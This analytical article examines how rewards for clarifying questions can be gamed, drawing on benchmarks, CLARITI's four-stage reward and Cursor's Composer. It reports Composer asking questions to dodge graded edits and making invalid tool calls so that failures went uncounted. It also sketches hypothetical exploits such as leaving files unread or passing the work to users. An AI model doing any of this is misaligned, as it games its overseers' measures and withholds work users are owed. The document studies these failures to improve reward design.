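# Goodhart effects when AI agents are scored or rewarded for asking and deferring

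## What is measured when an agent is scored on asking

AI agents are language models that carry out tasks by running commands, editing files and calling other software. Their instructions often leave out something the task depends on, and an agent can then either guess or ask the user. Agents guess a great deal, so researchers and companies have begun to give them credit for asking. But a score for asking is only a proxy for how much the questions help, which is harder to measure, and an agent can raise its score without becoming more helpful. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it was meant to measure once people or machines optimize for it.

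Suppose an engineer tells an agent to roll back this morning's release of a web service, but there were two, one to the test servers and one to the live servers that customers use. One agent decides that the engineer probably means the live servers and starts the rollback. Another asks which release the engineer means. A third asks whether it should go ahead with the rollback, the engineer says yes, and it rolls back the release it would have rolled back anyway. A score that only counts questions gives the second and third agents the same mark.

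Guessing is common, at least in operations work of this kind. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built UnderSpecBench, a benchmark of 69 families of DevOps tasks (maintaining software and the servers it runs on), each based on a documented incident, security flaw or tool behaviour. Within a family, they kept the environment and the one correct action fixed and changed only the wording of the request. The requests varied in how clearly they stated the intended action (four levels), how precisely they identified the target (four levels) and how much damage a mistake could do (two levels), giving 32 versions of each task and 2,208 prompts in total. They tested five combinations of model and agent software, with no human approving individual commands. A fixed program then compared the system before and after each run to see what the agent had changed.

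When the request named its target exactly, 67.9% of the runs in which an agent acted produced the intended change and nothing else. When the request was vaguest, agents still acted in about 60% of runs, but just 8.6% of those produced only the intended change, and three quarters hit a wrong target. Depending on the configuration, between 55.8% and 67.8% of the runs in which an agent acted touched the wrong thing or did more than the task required. The paper's abstract gives this range as a share of all runs, but according to the paper's table, the range over all runs is 27.0% to 46.3%. Possible damage made almost no difference to whether an agent acted.

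Ji and colleagues partly blame training, since rewarding agents for finishing tasks favours those that act. They would instead reward an agent for asking when the target or scope is unclear and for acting when the instruction is complete. For future work on the benchmark, they propose giving credit for clarification and for safe abstention, where the agent stops without doing harm.

Companies' published guidelines ask for much the same balance. *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for its Claude models, asks Claude to work from the most plausible reading of a request and to ask questions "in cases of genuine ambiguity". It also calls excessive caution a risk as real as harmfulness, a remark about helpfulness in general that applies to needless questions too. In the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) tells the assistant to consider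 which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". Its example of a misunderstanding is an assistant that deletes all the files when told to "clean up my desktop". Neither "genuine ambiguity" nor "as appropriate" specifies how much ambiguity justifies an interruption.

### The value of a question

Decision theory has an answer to that. A question is worth asking when the answer can be expected to improve the result by more than the question costs the user. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, write this out for language-model agents. The agent holds beliefs *b* about what the user wants. Let *V(b)* be the expected value of the best action open to it under those beliefs. A question *q* has several possible answers *y*, and each answer would move the agent to new beliefs *b_y*. With *c* as the cost of the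 question to the user,

net value of *q* = Σ *p(y)* · *V(b_y)* − *V(b)* − *c*

where the sum runs over the possible answers, each weighted by its probability. The agent asks the question with the highest net value, and if no question comes out above zero it acts.

Suppose the agent in the rollback example thinks it 75% likely that the engineer means the live servers, and suppose it completes 80% of rollbacks correctly once it has the right release. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, acting at once has an expected value of 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. Knowing the answer raises this to 0.8. If interrupting the engineer subtracts 0.05, the net value of asking is 0.8 − 0.6 − 0.05 = 0.15, so the agent should ask. Asking "Shall I go ahead?" leaves the expected value at 0.6 and still interrupts the engineer, so its net value is −0.05. If the engineer is in the middle of an emergency and an interruption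 subtracts 0.25, asking which release they mean also has a net value of −0.05, so an agent that asks is over-asking.

Whether a question is worth asking depends as much on the stakes as on the uncertainty. In one experiment, Dong and colleagues made a correct medical diagnosis worth 10 and a correct guess at an animal worth 1. A 0.2 rise in the chance of being right is then worth 2 in the first task and 0.2 in the second, so the same question can be worth asking in the diagnosis task but not in the guessing game. Across four kinds of task, they found that agents using the rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions.

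Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, add that an agent can also learn by acting, if the user can correct it afterwards. When corrections are easy, as with a draft answer, asking a question often gains nothing over making a first attempt. This doesn't apply to a rollback of live servers, which is harder to correct. They count the burden on the user of reading questions, writing answers and receiving a wrong action, and the user can set how much each one counts.

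They also show that, without a penalty for each question, asking is never worse in expectation than acting at once, provided the agent considers enough candidate actions. A score that omits this penalty therefore can't make an always-ask policy (an agent that asks on every task, whether or not anything is missing) look bad. The calculation assumes that the agent uses the answers well, and real agents may not. On ADAPT, a test of household planning, the method of Nguyen-Hien and colleagues satisfied around 6% more of the user's preferences than a baseline that always asked.

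The formula is a good definition of a question's value but a poor way to measure it. In both papers, a language model estimates the agent's beliefs and the answers a user might give, and the cost term is a setting. The true value of a question is the difference between the outcome when the agent asks and the outcome if it had acted instead, but only one of these happens on any one occasion.

### What evaluators measure instead

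Evaluators therefore use a proxy, something measurable that they score in place of what they want. The crudest proxy is whether the agent asked at all. For runs with no recorded action, Ji and colleagues have a language model read the agent's final message and label it as asking if it contains an answerable question about the target, the scope or the user's intent. A human annotator agreed with 85 of 100 of the model's labels, so the model detects questions fairly well. It can't assess whether an answer would have helped, because the setup has no user who replies.

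Some designers list the gaps in each task beforehand and check the agent's questions against the list, as in the benchmark HiL-Bench. Others measure how much an answer changed the agent's beliefs or its next action. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) takes this approach, arguing that models without such a signal drift towards generic, safe questions. But Nguyen-Hien and colleagues point out that a question can remove a lot of uncertainty about things irrelevant to the task. Designers can also ignore the questions and score only whether the task succeeded.

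Here is how the three agents fare under each measure, with the numbers from the rollback example.

| Measure | Guesses | Asks which release | Asks whether to go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent asked a question | no | yes | yes |
| Question matches a listed gap | no | yes | no |
| Answer changed beliefs or next action | no answer | yes | no |
| Expected task success | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Expected success minus cost to the user | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.55 |

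Only the bottom row puts the useless question below the guess. Task success comes close, but it treats the engineer's time as free.

### How a score becomes a target

A score for asking can do little damage while it is only reported, but it starts to shape agents when somebody uses it to choose between them. A company that releases the highest-scoring of ten versions of a model has optimized for that score, even though no model was trained on it. The same is true if the company uses the score to choose a prompt or a harness, the software that carries out the model's commands and returns the results.

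Training applies far more pressure. Reinforcement learning gives an agent a numerical reward for its attempt at a task, then adjusts the agent to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used version for language models, compares the rewards from several attempts at the same task and reinforces the attempts that scored above the group's average.

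Suppose four attempts at the rollback produce two guesses, one good question and one useless question. If the reward is 1 for asking and 0 otherwise, the average is 0.5, and GRPO strengthens both questions equally. After enough training, all four attempts contain a question and earn 1, so none scores above average and the reward does not favour good questions over useless ones. With the bottom row of the table as the reward, the original four attempts would average 0.625, and only the good question would score above that.

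An agent that learns to ask needs thousands of answers, and few people would be willing to give that many. Researchers instead use a simulated user, which is a language model or fixed program that replies in a person's place. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues give a language model the user's true intent and prompt it to play the user. It answers every question the agent asks, which real users do not always do. They use it for testing, but a simulated user can also supply answers during training.

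A company can also reward an agent during training based on whether real users keep its edits or complain about them. Asking a question may earn credit in such a system, or it may let the agent avoid a penalty it would have received for doing the work, as happened with a model behind the coding tool Cursor.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down when someone relies on them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as occurring when optimization causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse.

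Optimizing for a proxy does not always reduce true performance. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, optimized agents in small artificial worlds, such as grids of at most 14 by 14 squares, for proxy rewards that differed from the true reward to varying degrees. In 19.3% of the experiments, true performance first rose and then fell as optimization pressure increased. That share depends on which worlds and proxies they sampled, so it is not a forecast for language models. The shape of the curve is more useful. Performance improved early on even in the runs where it later fell, so early gains from training against an asking score are weak evidence that the training will keep helping. The drop was less likely when the proxy was close to the true reward.

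Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms. The simplest is *regressional* Goodhart, in which the proxy equals the goal plus some noise, so selecting for the proxy also selects for the noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team drafted by height alone. Suppose a company compares twenty agents using an automated judge of question quality and keeps the top scorer. The winner probably asks good questions, but it probably also got lucky with the judge. If true quality and the judge's errors follow normal distributions of equal spread, an agent that scores ten points above average is expected to be only five points above average in true quality. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable with any inexact measure.

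*Extremal* Goodhart is worse because it can reverse the relationship. Suppose that among agents that ask up to three questions per task, those that ask more succeed more often. Training on the number of questions might produce an agent that asks thirty, far outside the observed range. Perhaps each additional question always helped less than the one before, but the original data covered too narrow a range to show it. Or perhaps the situation changes because the user has stopped reading by the tenth question and replies "whatever you think".

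In *causal* Goodhart, intervening on the proxy does not advance the goal. An agent that notices a gap in its instructions is more likely to ask and also more likely to do the task well, so asking correlates with success. If every agent is required to ask one question before it starts, the asking rate rises, but the agents are no better at noticing gaps. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a parallel example from ordinary chatbot training. Informative answers tend to be longer, so a reward model learns to score longer answers higher, and training then produces longer answers that are no better.

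UnderSpecBench shows that an agent can ask far more often without overstepping less. The model Codex-5.1-mini asked a question in 10.5% of runs in one harness and 31.8% in another, but the share of all runs in which it touched a wrong target or exceeded its scope was nearly the same, at 32.2% and 32.6%. Clean successes fell from 25.3% to 15.5%. The comparison is weak evidence of how useful the questions were, because the harnesses differ in other ways and nobody was there to reply, so a question could not lead to a finished task.

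The last mechanism, *adversarial* Goodhart, involves an agent that responds to the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant tell the (possibly apocryphal) story of British officials in colonial India who paid a bounty for dead cobras, which led some people to breed them. In their model, the bounty adds the official's measure to the agent's existing goals, and the agent finds a way to raise the measure that the official had not considered. Similarly, an AI agent rewarded for every gap in its information that it closes by asking could leave the file containing the answer unread so that it still has something to ask about. This would be reward hacking, behaviour that earns reward in training without serving the goal behind it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes its models as too weak for adversarial strategies but says that later systems might manage them. However, an agent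 could learn to skip the file without planning to, because if doing so happens to earn more reward in a few attempts, training will make it more common.

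## Perfunctory, redundant and generic questions

The easiest way for an agent to earn credit for asking is to ask something that doesn't matter. A question is perfunctory if its answer would change nothing, as when the agent in the rollback example asks whether it should go ahead. It is redundant if the user has already given the answer. A generic question, such as "Can you give me more details?", would fit almost any task.

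### Credit for any question

In *AM-BENCH*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) counted how often agents ask when a task leaves something out. They adapted 48 computer tasks, such as setting folder permissions or scheduling a meeting. Each task has one complete version and six versions with an ambiguous or missing goal, context or constraint. They ran five models in each of four harnesses, three times per version, for a total of 20,160 runs.

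A run counts as clarifying if the agent makes at least one explicit request to the user for information or permission that the task needs. GPT-5.5 applied this label and the researchers audited it. The request counts even if no answer follows, the agent carries on regardless or the run times out. In fact no answer ever follows, because the experiment has no user who replies. To estimate what the questions might have achieved, Huang and colleagues replace the outcome of each clarifying run with the results of the same model and harness on the complete version of the task:

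estimated success = (1 − *C*) · *J* + *C* · *F*

Here *C* is 1 if the run contains a request and 0 otherwise. *J* is 1 if the agent finished the task without breaking a constraint, which counts as success, and 0 otherwise. *F* is the share of the three matching complete-information runs that succeeded. When the goal was missing, agents asked in 31.8% of runs and succeeded in 12.5%, while the estimated success rate is 36.6%.

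This lets the researchers compare systems without depending on how one simulated user answers. The method is reasonable as long as agents ask only because they are stuck. For example, one agent that had to filter bank transactions asked which company to look for and where to write the output, and it needed both answers to do the task.

Used as a training reward, the same formula would reward almost any question. In the version of the meeting task with missing constraints, the agent must find three time slots and write them to a named file, but the instructions omit the rule against opening a packet of protected credentials. Across all tasks, no run with missing constraints succeeded, because every run that finished the task broke a constraint the agent hadn't been told about. Suppose four training attempts at the meeting task all open the packet, and one of them also asks what to call the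 output file, which the instructions already state. The labelling rules don't exclude questions that the instructions already answer, so this one would probably count. If the agent succeeds in two of its three complete-information runs, the attempt with the question gets 0.67 and the others get 0. GRPO would reinforce only the attempt with the pointless question. This would happen even if the agent opened the packet before asking, because the substitution drops any violation that came before the request.

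Under this reward, agents that asked one such question in every run would average 76.5%, which is their success rate on complete tasks, no matter how little information the incomplete versions contained.

The estimate could also mislead a company that used it only to choose a harness. Agents in the NullClaw harness asked questions in 26.6% of the incomplete runs, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three harnesses. NullClaw's observed success rate was 19.9%, below Codex's 22.2%, but its estimated success rate was higher, at 36.0% against 29.6%. Neither comparison shows which harness is better, because the observed rates penalize an agent that stops for an answer it never gets, while the estimate assumes that every question brings complete information and that the agent uses it perfectly.

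Huang and colleagues state these assumptions and use the estimate for analysis, not training. They advise harness developers to track what agents ask for, how tasks turn out and how often agents interrupt unnecessarily. They also say a higher clarification rate alone is not the goal.

Some training rewards include a term for asking at all. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) describes one that depends on whether the model asked and whether the query is labeled ambiguous, and pairs it with a separate score for how much each answer helps. The reward in *When and What to Ask* (2026) instead penalizes empty questions. A judge compares each question with a checklist for the query, and the model gets −0.8 if the question targets nothing on the list, 0.8 if it targets at least one item and 1.0 if it covers them all. But answering too early earns −2.0, so a model that can't tell what is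 missing still does better at that point by asking an empty question than by answering.

### How CLARITI's reward checks a question

In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) designed a reward around the ways a question can be useless. They trained CLARITI, a model with 8 billion parameters, only to read a software bug report and write questions for the person who filed it. A separate coding agent then uses the report and the answers to try to fix the bug.

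The reward is a proxy based on two studies of what makes questions useful. The researchers rejected the obvious alternative, rewarding questions by whether the fix works, as too expensive because every set of questions would require running the coding agent for up to 30 steps. A pass or fail also wouldn't show which question had helped.

The first study estimated which information in a bug report matters most to a coding agent's success. GPT-5 rewrote real bug reports to remove up to three of six categories of information: error information, expected behaviour, implementation details, steps to reproduce the bug, software versions and external references. On 700 rewritten reports, the agent's success rate was 23.7%, compared with 43.8% on the full versions. The researchers then used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among several factors, to estimate how strongly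 each category was associated with success. Error information ranked first, but the confidence intervals overlapped, and the researchers call the ranking an indicative trend.

In the second study, Vijayvargiya and colleagues examined whether users could answer the coding agent's questions. They call a question *answerable* if the full report contains the requested information and the shortened report doesn't. A request for a stack trace (the list of function calls a program was making when it crashed) is typically answerable, but few users could say in what order a program's internal components run. As the number of questions grew, the agent's success levelled off and the share of answerable questions fell.

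DeepSeek-V3 generated the training data, which consisted of shortened reports and matching questions from a separate collection of software projects. Qwen3 8B was fine-tuned on 3,000 of these pairs, so it learned by imitation. The fine-tuned model's main failings were that it often asked about details already in the report and that it reused generic templates. It had not yet been rewarded for asking, so these failings were not Goodhart effects, but reinforcement learning with a careless reward could have strengthened both.

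The reinforcement learning used GRPO on 1,000 further reports, with eight attempts at each. Another language model, Qwen3 32B, judged every set of questions in four stages.

The first stage penalizes redundant questions:

non-redundancy = 1 − (redundant questions ÷ all questions)

The judge tries to answer each question from the shortened report alone, then decides which of the questions it could answer were redundant. If more than half were redundant, the score is below 0.5 and the set of questions earns nothing from later stages.

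The redundancy check comes first because redundant questions would otherwise score well on answerability. The full report contains nearly everything in the shortened one, so it also contains their answers. In the paper's example, a report that a build fails with exit code 1 is followed by the question "What exit code does the build return?" If CLARITI asks four questions and three only turn statements from the report into questions, its non-redundancy score is 0.25, and it gets no credit for the user being able to answer those three.

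The second stage is for generic questions:

diversity = 1 − (similar questions ÷ all questions)

The judge compares the questions with each other and with the model's last two sets. A score below 0.5 again cuts off the later stages. This is meant to prevent *template collapse*, in which the model learns to ask the same few stock questions about every bug, such as a broad request for version numbers. Stock questions can pass the first stage because no particular report answers them. They may also look informative, because a broad question can bring a long reply. *InfoPO* (2026) calls exploiting this "open-question reward hacking" and gives "Could you tell me more?" as an example of a generic question.

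A question can be specific and new but still impossible for the user to answer, so the third stage measures

answerability = answerable questions ÷ all questions

The judge now tries to answer each question from the full report. It rejects questions that don't ask for specific information and questions about internals the report doesn't describe.

The last stage assigns each question to a category and averages the categories' weights from the first study:

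relevance = (1 ÷ *N*) · Σ *w*(category of question *i*)

where *N* is the number of questions and the sum runs over all of them. Error information has the largest weight. Vijayvargiya and colleagues argue that without this stage the model would mostly ask about whatever reports most often omit, which may not be what the coding agent most needs. Their evidence for such a mismatch is unclear. Their text names expected behaviour as the most frequently missing category, but their table of frequencies names error information. If the table is right, the most commonly missing category is also the one with the largest weight, and there is much less of a mismatch to correct.

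The final reward is the average of the four scores. The paper claims that the order of the stages prevents the model from gaming one score in isolation, and that equal weighting makes simple reward hacking less effective.

### What the trained model achieved

Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested CLARITI on 250 shortened reports from projects outside its training data. A simulated user answered from the full report, and a fix counted as a success only if it passed all the project's tests. GPT-5 replaced Qwen3 32B as the judge of the questions.

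| Questions written by | Success | Questions per report | Answerability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | – | – | – |
| GPT-5 Nano | 29.6% | 5.2 | 0.339 | 0.576 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 | 0.369 | 0.580 |
| CLARITI, fine-tuning only | 24.2% | 1.5 | 0.382 | 0.583 |
| CLARITI without the answerability stage | 24.4% | 2.5 | 0.341 | 0.613 |
| CLARITI without the relevance stage | 32.0% | 2.2 | 0.390 | 0.596 |
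| CLARITI, all stages | 36.8% | 3.0 | 0.373 | 0.622 |
| Nobody (agent given the full report) | 41.6% | – | – | – |

CLARITI's questions closed three quarters of the gap between the shortened and the full reports. Its lead over GPT-5 is only three bugs out of 250, so the two are about equally successful. But CLARITI asked 41% fewer questions, which is the more impressive result if each question takes up the user's time. It also asked about error information in 26.4% of its questions, compared with 10.2% of GPT-5's.

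One bug report described unwanted spaces in a PDF. CLARITI asked for screenshots of the correct and incorrect output, an example that reproduced the problem and the relevant software versions, and the judge found all three questions answerable. GPT-5, among other things, asked the user to inspect a generated file and say whether the spaces were explicit or came from the typesetting program's internal spacing. For another bug, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Nano asked only unanswerable questions, and CLARITI asked nothing. Vijayvargiya and colleagues think this restraint is probably a by-product of penalizing bad questions, not a policy the model explicitly learned.

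These results are good evidence that rewarding more than the presence of a question can produce a more useful set of questions. A fix counts as a success only if it passes the tests, so CLARITI couldn't have raised its success rate just by scoring better with the judge.

### How well the four stages resist gaming

The results are weaker evidence that the stages stop the exploits they target. Neither the main text nor the appendix reports a version trained without the non-redundancy stage or the diversity stage, the two aimed at redundant and generic questions. The paper says that without the first, the model turns stated facts into questions, and that the second keeps it from settling on templates. These claims are plausible, since the fine-tuned model already tended to do both and most of its sets failed the non-redundancy check early in training. But without comparisons to such versions,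 we can't tell how much each stage contributed, or whether answerability and relevance alone would have been enough.

The diversity check also looks easy to evade. It compares each set of questions with only the previous two, so a model might pass by rotating through several templates. A model could also insert a name from the report into a stock question. The paper describes CLARITI's questions about the PDF as tailored to the bug, but the request for software versions, in the abridged form printed there, would suit almost any report.

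The formulas can also reward redundant questions. The paper gives two sets of category weights, and the relevance scores in the table were probably calculated with the set in its appendix, which nearly reproduces them. That set gives error information a weight of 1 and reproduction steps a weight of 0.42. Suppose CLARITI asks one question, about how to reproduce a bug, which the full report can't answer. It scores 1 for non-redundancy, 1 for diversity, 0 for answerability and 0.42 for relevance, an average of 0.61. If it then adds the question about the exit code, half its questions are redundant, which is just within the limit, and non-redundancy falls to 0.5. Diversity stays at 1, but answerability rises to 0.5, because the full report gives the exit code, and relevance rises to 0.71. Adding the useless question therefore raises the average to 0.68.

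If the original question had been answerable, adding the redundant one would have lowered the average from 0.86 to 0.80. For a typical CLARITI set, with three questions of which one is answerable, adding a redundant question leaves the average roughly unchanged. This is a weakness in the incentive, but the paper reports no sign that CLARITI exploited it, and CLARITI's non-redundancy score improved during training.

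A second weakness is that every stage scores only the questions the model asks, not the gaps it leaves open. Suppose a report omits the error message, the expected output and the software version. One answerable question about the error message earns the maximum reward of 1. Three answerable questions that cover all the gaps earn 0.93, because the other two categories have lower weights. A model that maximized this reward would ask a few safe questions and guess the rest. Ask-F1 would penalize that, because it also counts the share of gaps resolved.

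CLARITI did not show this pattern. The number of questions rose from 1.5 per report after fine-tuning to 3.0 after reinforcement learning. The training lasted only about 200 steps and included a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned model, so the result doesn't show what stronger optimization would do. Karwowski and colleagues found in their artificial worlds that early improvement can be followed by a decline.

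Answerability did not track success either. GPT-5 judged 38.2% of the questions answerable after fine-tuning alone and 37.3% after the full training, while the coding agent's success rose by more than half. The version without the relevance stage had the highest answerability, 39.0%, but solved fewer bugs than the full version.

The answerability stage may have helped despite the slight fall, because the share of answerable questions tends to drop as a model asks more, and CLARITI asked twice as many. Without that stage in training, the share fell to 34.1%. The scoring may also favor the fine-tuned model. According to the appendix, the analysis of answerability discards redundant questions. If the table follows the same rule, the 38.2% leaves out the redundant questions that the fine-tuned model so often asked.

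Removing the answerability stage cut success to 24.4%, barely above the rate with no questions. Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that unanswerable questions harm the coding agent by filling its context with useless material. Their figures fit this explanation poorly. Multiplying the averages in the table gives about 1.6 unanswerable questions per report for the version without the stage, 1.9 for the full version and 3.2 for GPT-5. The full version and GPT-5 therefore asked more unanswerable questions, yet they solved many more bugs. The versions without the answerability stage and without the relevance stage both asked about 0.9 answerable questions per report, but their success rates were 24.4% and 32.0%. Something other than the number of answerable or unanswerable questions must account for much of the difference.

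The loss of 31 bugs without the answerability stage is too large to be explained by the choice of test reports, although a second training run might have given a different figure. The loss of 12 bugs without the relevance stage could be chance. The relevance weights are also less reliable than they look, because they are averages of absolute Shapley values. They measure how much a category shifts the prediction of success but not in which direction, so a category that tended to mislead the coding agent could receive a high weight.

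Finally, the evaluation relies heavily on GPT-5, which removed information from the bug reports, played the user and judged the questions. Training used a different judge, which makes it less likely that CLARITI merely learned one model's preferences, and the software tests provide a check that doesn't depend on a language model's judgment. But the reward and the simulated user both rely on the full bug report as the record of what a user knows, and Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that real users may know more or less than it contains. For example, a real user could often run the tests and share the output in a minute, but a request for that output counts as answerable only if the original report included it.

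## Questions that avoid graded work or pass responsibility to the user

CLARITI only writes questions, so a useless question can raise its reward only if the judge scores that question well. An agent that also does the work can benefit from asking even when the reward gives no credit for questions, because while it waits for an answer it produces nothing that could be marked down. Cursor, which makes the coding tool of the same name, found that its own model had learned to avoid graded work by asking questions.

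### How Composer learned to ask instead of editing

Composer is the model that writes and edits code for Cursor's users. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor trains it on live use. Developers usually train coding models in simulated environments. Jackson and colleagues argue that the computer is fairly easy to simulate but its user is not, and that a model playing the user always introduces some error. Cursor therefore releases a version of Composer to its customers, turns their responses into rewards and adjusts the model accordingly. Each cycle takes about five hours and uses billions of tokens (word fragments) of user interactions. Before each release, Cursor runs its own tests on the new version to check that it hasn't become significantly worse.

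Part of Composer's reward came from its edits. At one point, the model learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it lost no reward for code it didn't write. Cursor wants Composer to ask about ambiguous requests and to avoid editing too eagerly, so some increase in questions would have been welcome. But because of a quirk in the reward function, Jackson and colleagues write, "the incentive never reverses", whereas a sound reward would at some point make asking more often lose more than it gains. They say that editing rates fall "precipitously" if nobody intervenes. Cursor noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward function, which stabilized the behaviour.

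Composer had also learned a cruder way to avoid a bad score. It reads files and runs commands by calling tools, and Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid call. Composer began making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, so the failures never counted. Cursor fixed this by treating invalid calls as negative examples. This was easy because invalid calls are never useful, but Cursor couldn't treat every question as a failure because some questions are useful.

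Jackson and colleagues plot the percentage of edits over time but give no editing rates in the text. They don't publish the reward formula, the quirk, the change that fixed it or any of the questions Composer asked, and nobody outside Cursor has published a check of the account. The basic story is credible because a company has little reason to invent a flaw in its own product, but the size of the effect and the number of useless questions are unknown. Jackson and colleagues also describe Composer as "recognizing" that it would escape punishment, but they show no evidence of such reasoning, and training could have produced the habit without it.

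Cursor argues that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but harder to get away with, because real users complain when an agent doesn't do its job. In simulated training, a model that cheats just gets a higher score. Consistent with this, Cursor later reported unexpected reward hacking in the synthetic tasks it used to train Composer 2.5. But the argument holds only if the reward captures what users want, and it didn't for questions that avoided graded work. The agent was still rewarded for asking them, even though they went to real users.

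Some measures of user satisfaction would also have missed the problem. Jackson and colleagues compared versions of Composer 1.5 and report that the model's edits persisted in users' code 2.28% more often and that dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These are good signs, but an agent can also raise edit persistence by avoiding difficult edits. Suppose half of all requests are easy, with a 90% chance that the user keeps the edit, and half are hard, with a 40% chance. An agent that attempts everything has 65% of its edits kept. If it only asks questions on the hard half and never makes those edits, the figure rises to 90%, but users keep 45 edits per 100 requests instead of 65. Jackson and colleagues don't say whether they measured persistence per edit or per request.

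Tests before each release can also miss a gradual decline if they only compare each version with the previous one. With a new version every five hours, a drop of half a percentage point per version adds up to about 17 points in a week.

According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor's researchers watch for new habits during training and add rewards to correct them. For example, the model started leaving long chains of reasoning in code comments. They also test how Composer handles ambiguous prompts and whether it refrains from editing when a user's question doesn't call for an edit. An agent that never edited anything could do well on the second test, so the test can't detect an agent that avoids work unless it also includes tasks where the right response is to edit.

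### Why a useless question can beat an attempt

An invented reward, which isn't Cursor's, illustrates how such an incentive can arise. Suppose an edit earns 1 if the user keeps it and costs 1 if the user rejects it, and a question earns 0. If the user would keep the agent's edit with probability *p*, the expected reward for editing is

*p* · 1 + (1 − *p*) · (−1) = 2*p* − 1

This is negative whenever *p* is below one half, so the agent does better by asking.

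This calculation doesn't depend on the user's answer. Suppose a user asks the agent to fix an occasional crash. The request is clear, the user knows nothing more about the cause, and the agent has a 40% chance of writing a fix the user would keep. An attempt is worth −0.2, while asking "Can you tell me more about the crash?" is worth 0. The user has nothing to add, so the agent's chance stays at 40% and asking another question is still worth more than trying.

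The user would probably prefer an attempt. If a working fix is worth 1 to them and reviewing a bad one is worth −0.2, an attempt is worth 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.28 on average. The attempt would also give the agent feedback. An agent that stops trying a certain kind of edit gets no more practice at it, so its chance of success may never rise above one half. This may be one way an incentive to ask becomes permanent, although we don't know whether it played any part at Cursor.

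The size of the penalty determines how confident the agent must be before it edits. If the penalty for a rejected edit is *L* instead of 1, the threshold for *p* is *L* ÷ (1 + *L*). *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) uses the same kind of rule to test when language models say "I don't know", with penalties of 1, 3 and 4 that imply thresholds of 50%, 75% and 80%. A company that raises the penalty to prevent harmful edits therefore also increases the number of tasks on which asking a useless question has a higher expected score than editing.

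The agent can follow the threshold only if it can estimate *p*. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a similar rule in training and cautions that the incentive doesn't ensure that a model can accurately estimate its chance of being right. An agent that underestimates this chance will ask even more often than the reward favours.

### Chow's rule and what it leaves out

The threshold is an instance of Chow's rule, which comes from research on classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. Chow (1957) studied character recognition and gave separate weights to correct recognitions, errors and rejections, where the machine declines to choose. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, state the rule in its modern form. An error costs 1, a rejection costs *c* and a correct answer costs nothing.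 The classifier should reject an input *x* when its most probable category *y* satisfies

max *P*(*y* | *x*) ≤ 1 − *c*

With *c* = 0.2, it should answer only if it is more than 80% sure. The invented reward corresponds to *c* = 0.5, because the reward for asking a question (0) is halfway between the rewards for success (1) and failure (−1).

Chow's rule suits a classifier because a rejection ends the classifier's part in the task. If the classifier rejects a medical scan, a doctor can look at the scan instead, and *c* accounts for the doctor's time. But an agent that asks a clarifying question still has to do the task afterward. The value of asking therefore depends on how much the answer would raise the agent's chance of success, as in the value-of-a-question formula, while Chow's rule uses only the chance before the question.

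The same reward also discourages good questions. Suppose another user asks for a chart, and the agent has a 70% chance of success because it doesn't know which of two datasets to use. Asking which one the user wants would raise this to 95%. But making the chart right away has an expected reward of 0.4, while asking a question earns 0, so the agent guesses.

This is how the agent would handle both requests under four versions of the reward, with the expected reward for each option in brackets.

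| Reward for a question | Crash: 40%, and an answer doesn't help | Chart: 70%, and an answer raises it to 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0, and nothing later counts | Asks (0 against −0.2) | Edits (0.4 against 0) |
| −0.1, and nothing later counts | Asks (−0.1 against −0.2) | Edits (0.4 against −0.1) |
| −0.3, and nothing later counts | Edits (−0.2 against −0.3) | Edits (0.4 against −0.3) |
| −0.1, plus the reward for the later edit | Edits (−0.2 against −0.3) | Asks (0.8 against 0.4) |

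Penalizing questions makes the agent ask less often, but doesn't by itself make it ask better questions. The penalty only lowers the threshold from 50% to 45% or 35%. The agent chooses correctly on both requests only when the question also receives whatever reward the later edit receives.

Even this version needs a score for tasks on which the agent never edits. If they score 0, the agent can ask about the crash, lose 0.1 and give up, which still beats the −0.2 it expects from trying. If they score −1, like a rejected edit, the agent gains by attempting everything, however poor its chances. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in tests that reward guessing by giving one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". The score for giving up has to be between −1 and 0, at a point that depends on how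 much harm a bad edit does.

### Getting the user to do the work

Tying a question's reward to the later edit can also be gamed, because an answer can raise the agent's chance of success by doing the agent's job. Suppose the agent working on the crash asks the user to find the faulty function and paste in a corrected version. If the user does, the agent's chance of success might rise from 40% to 95%. With a penalty of 0.1 for asking, the question earns 0.8, the same as the good question about the chart.

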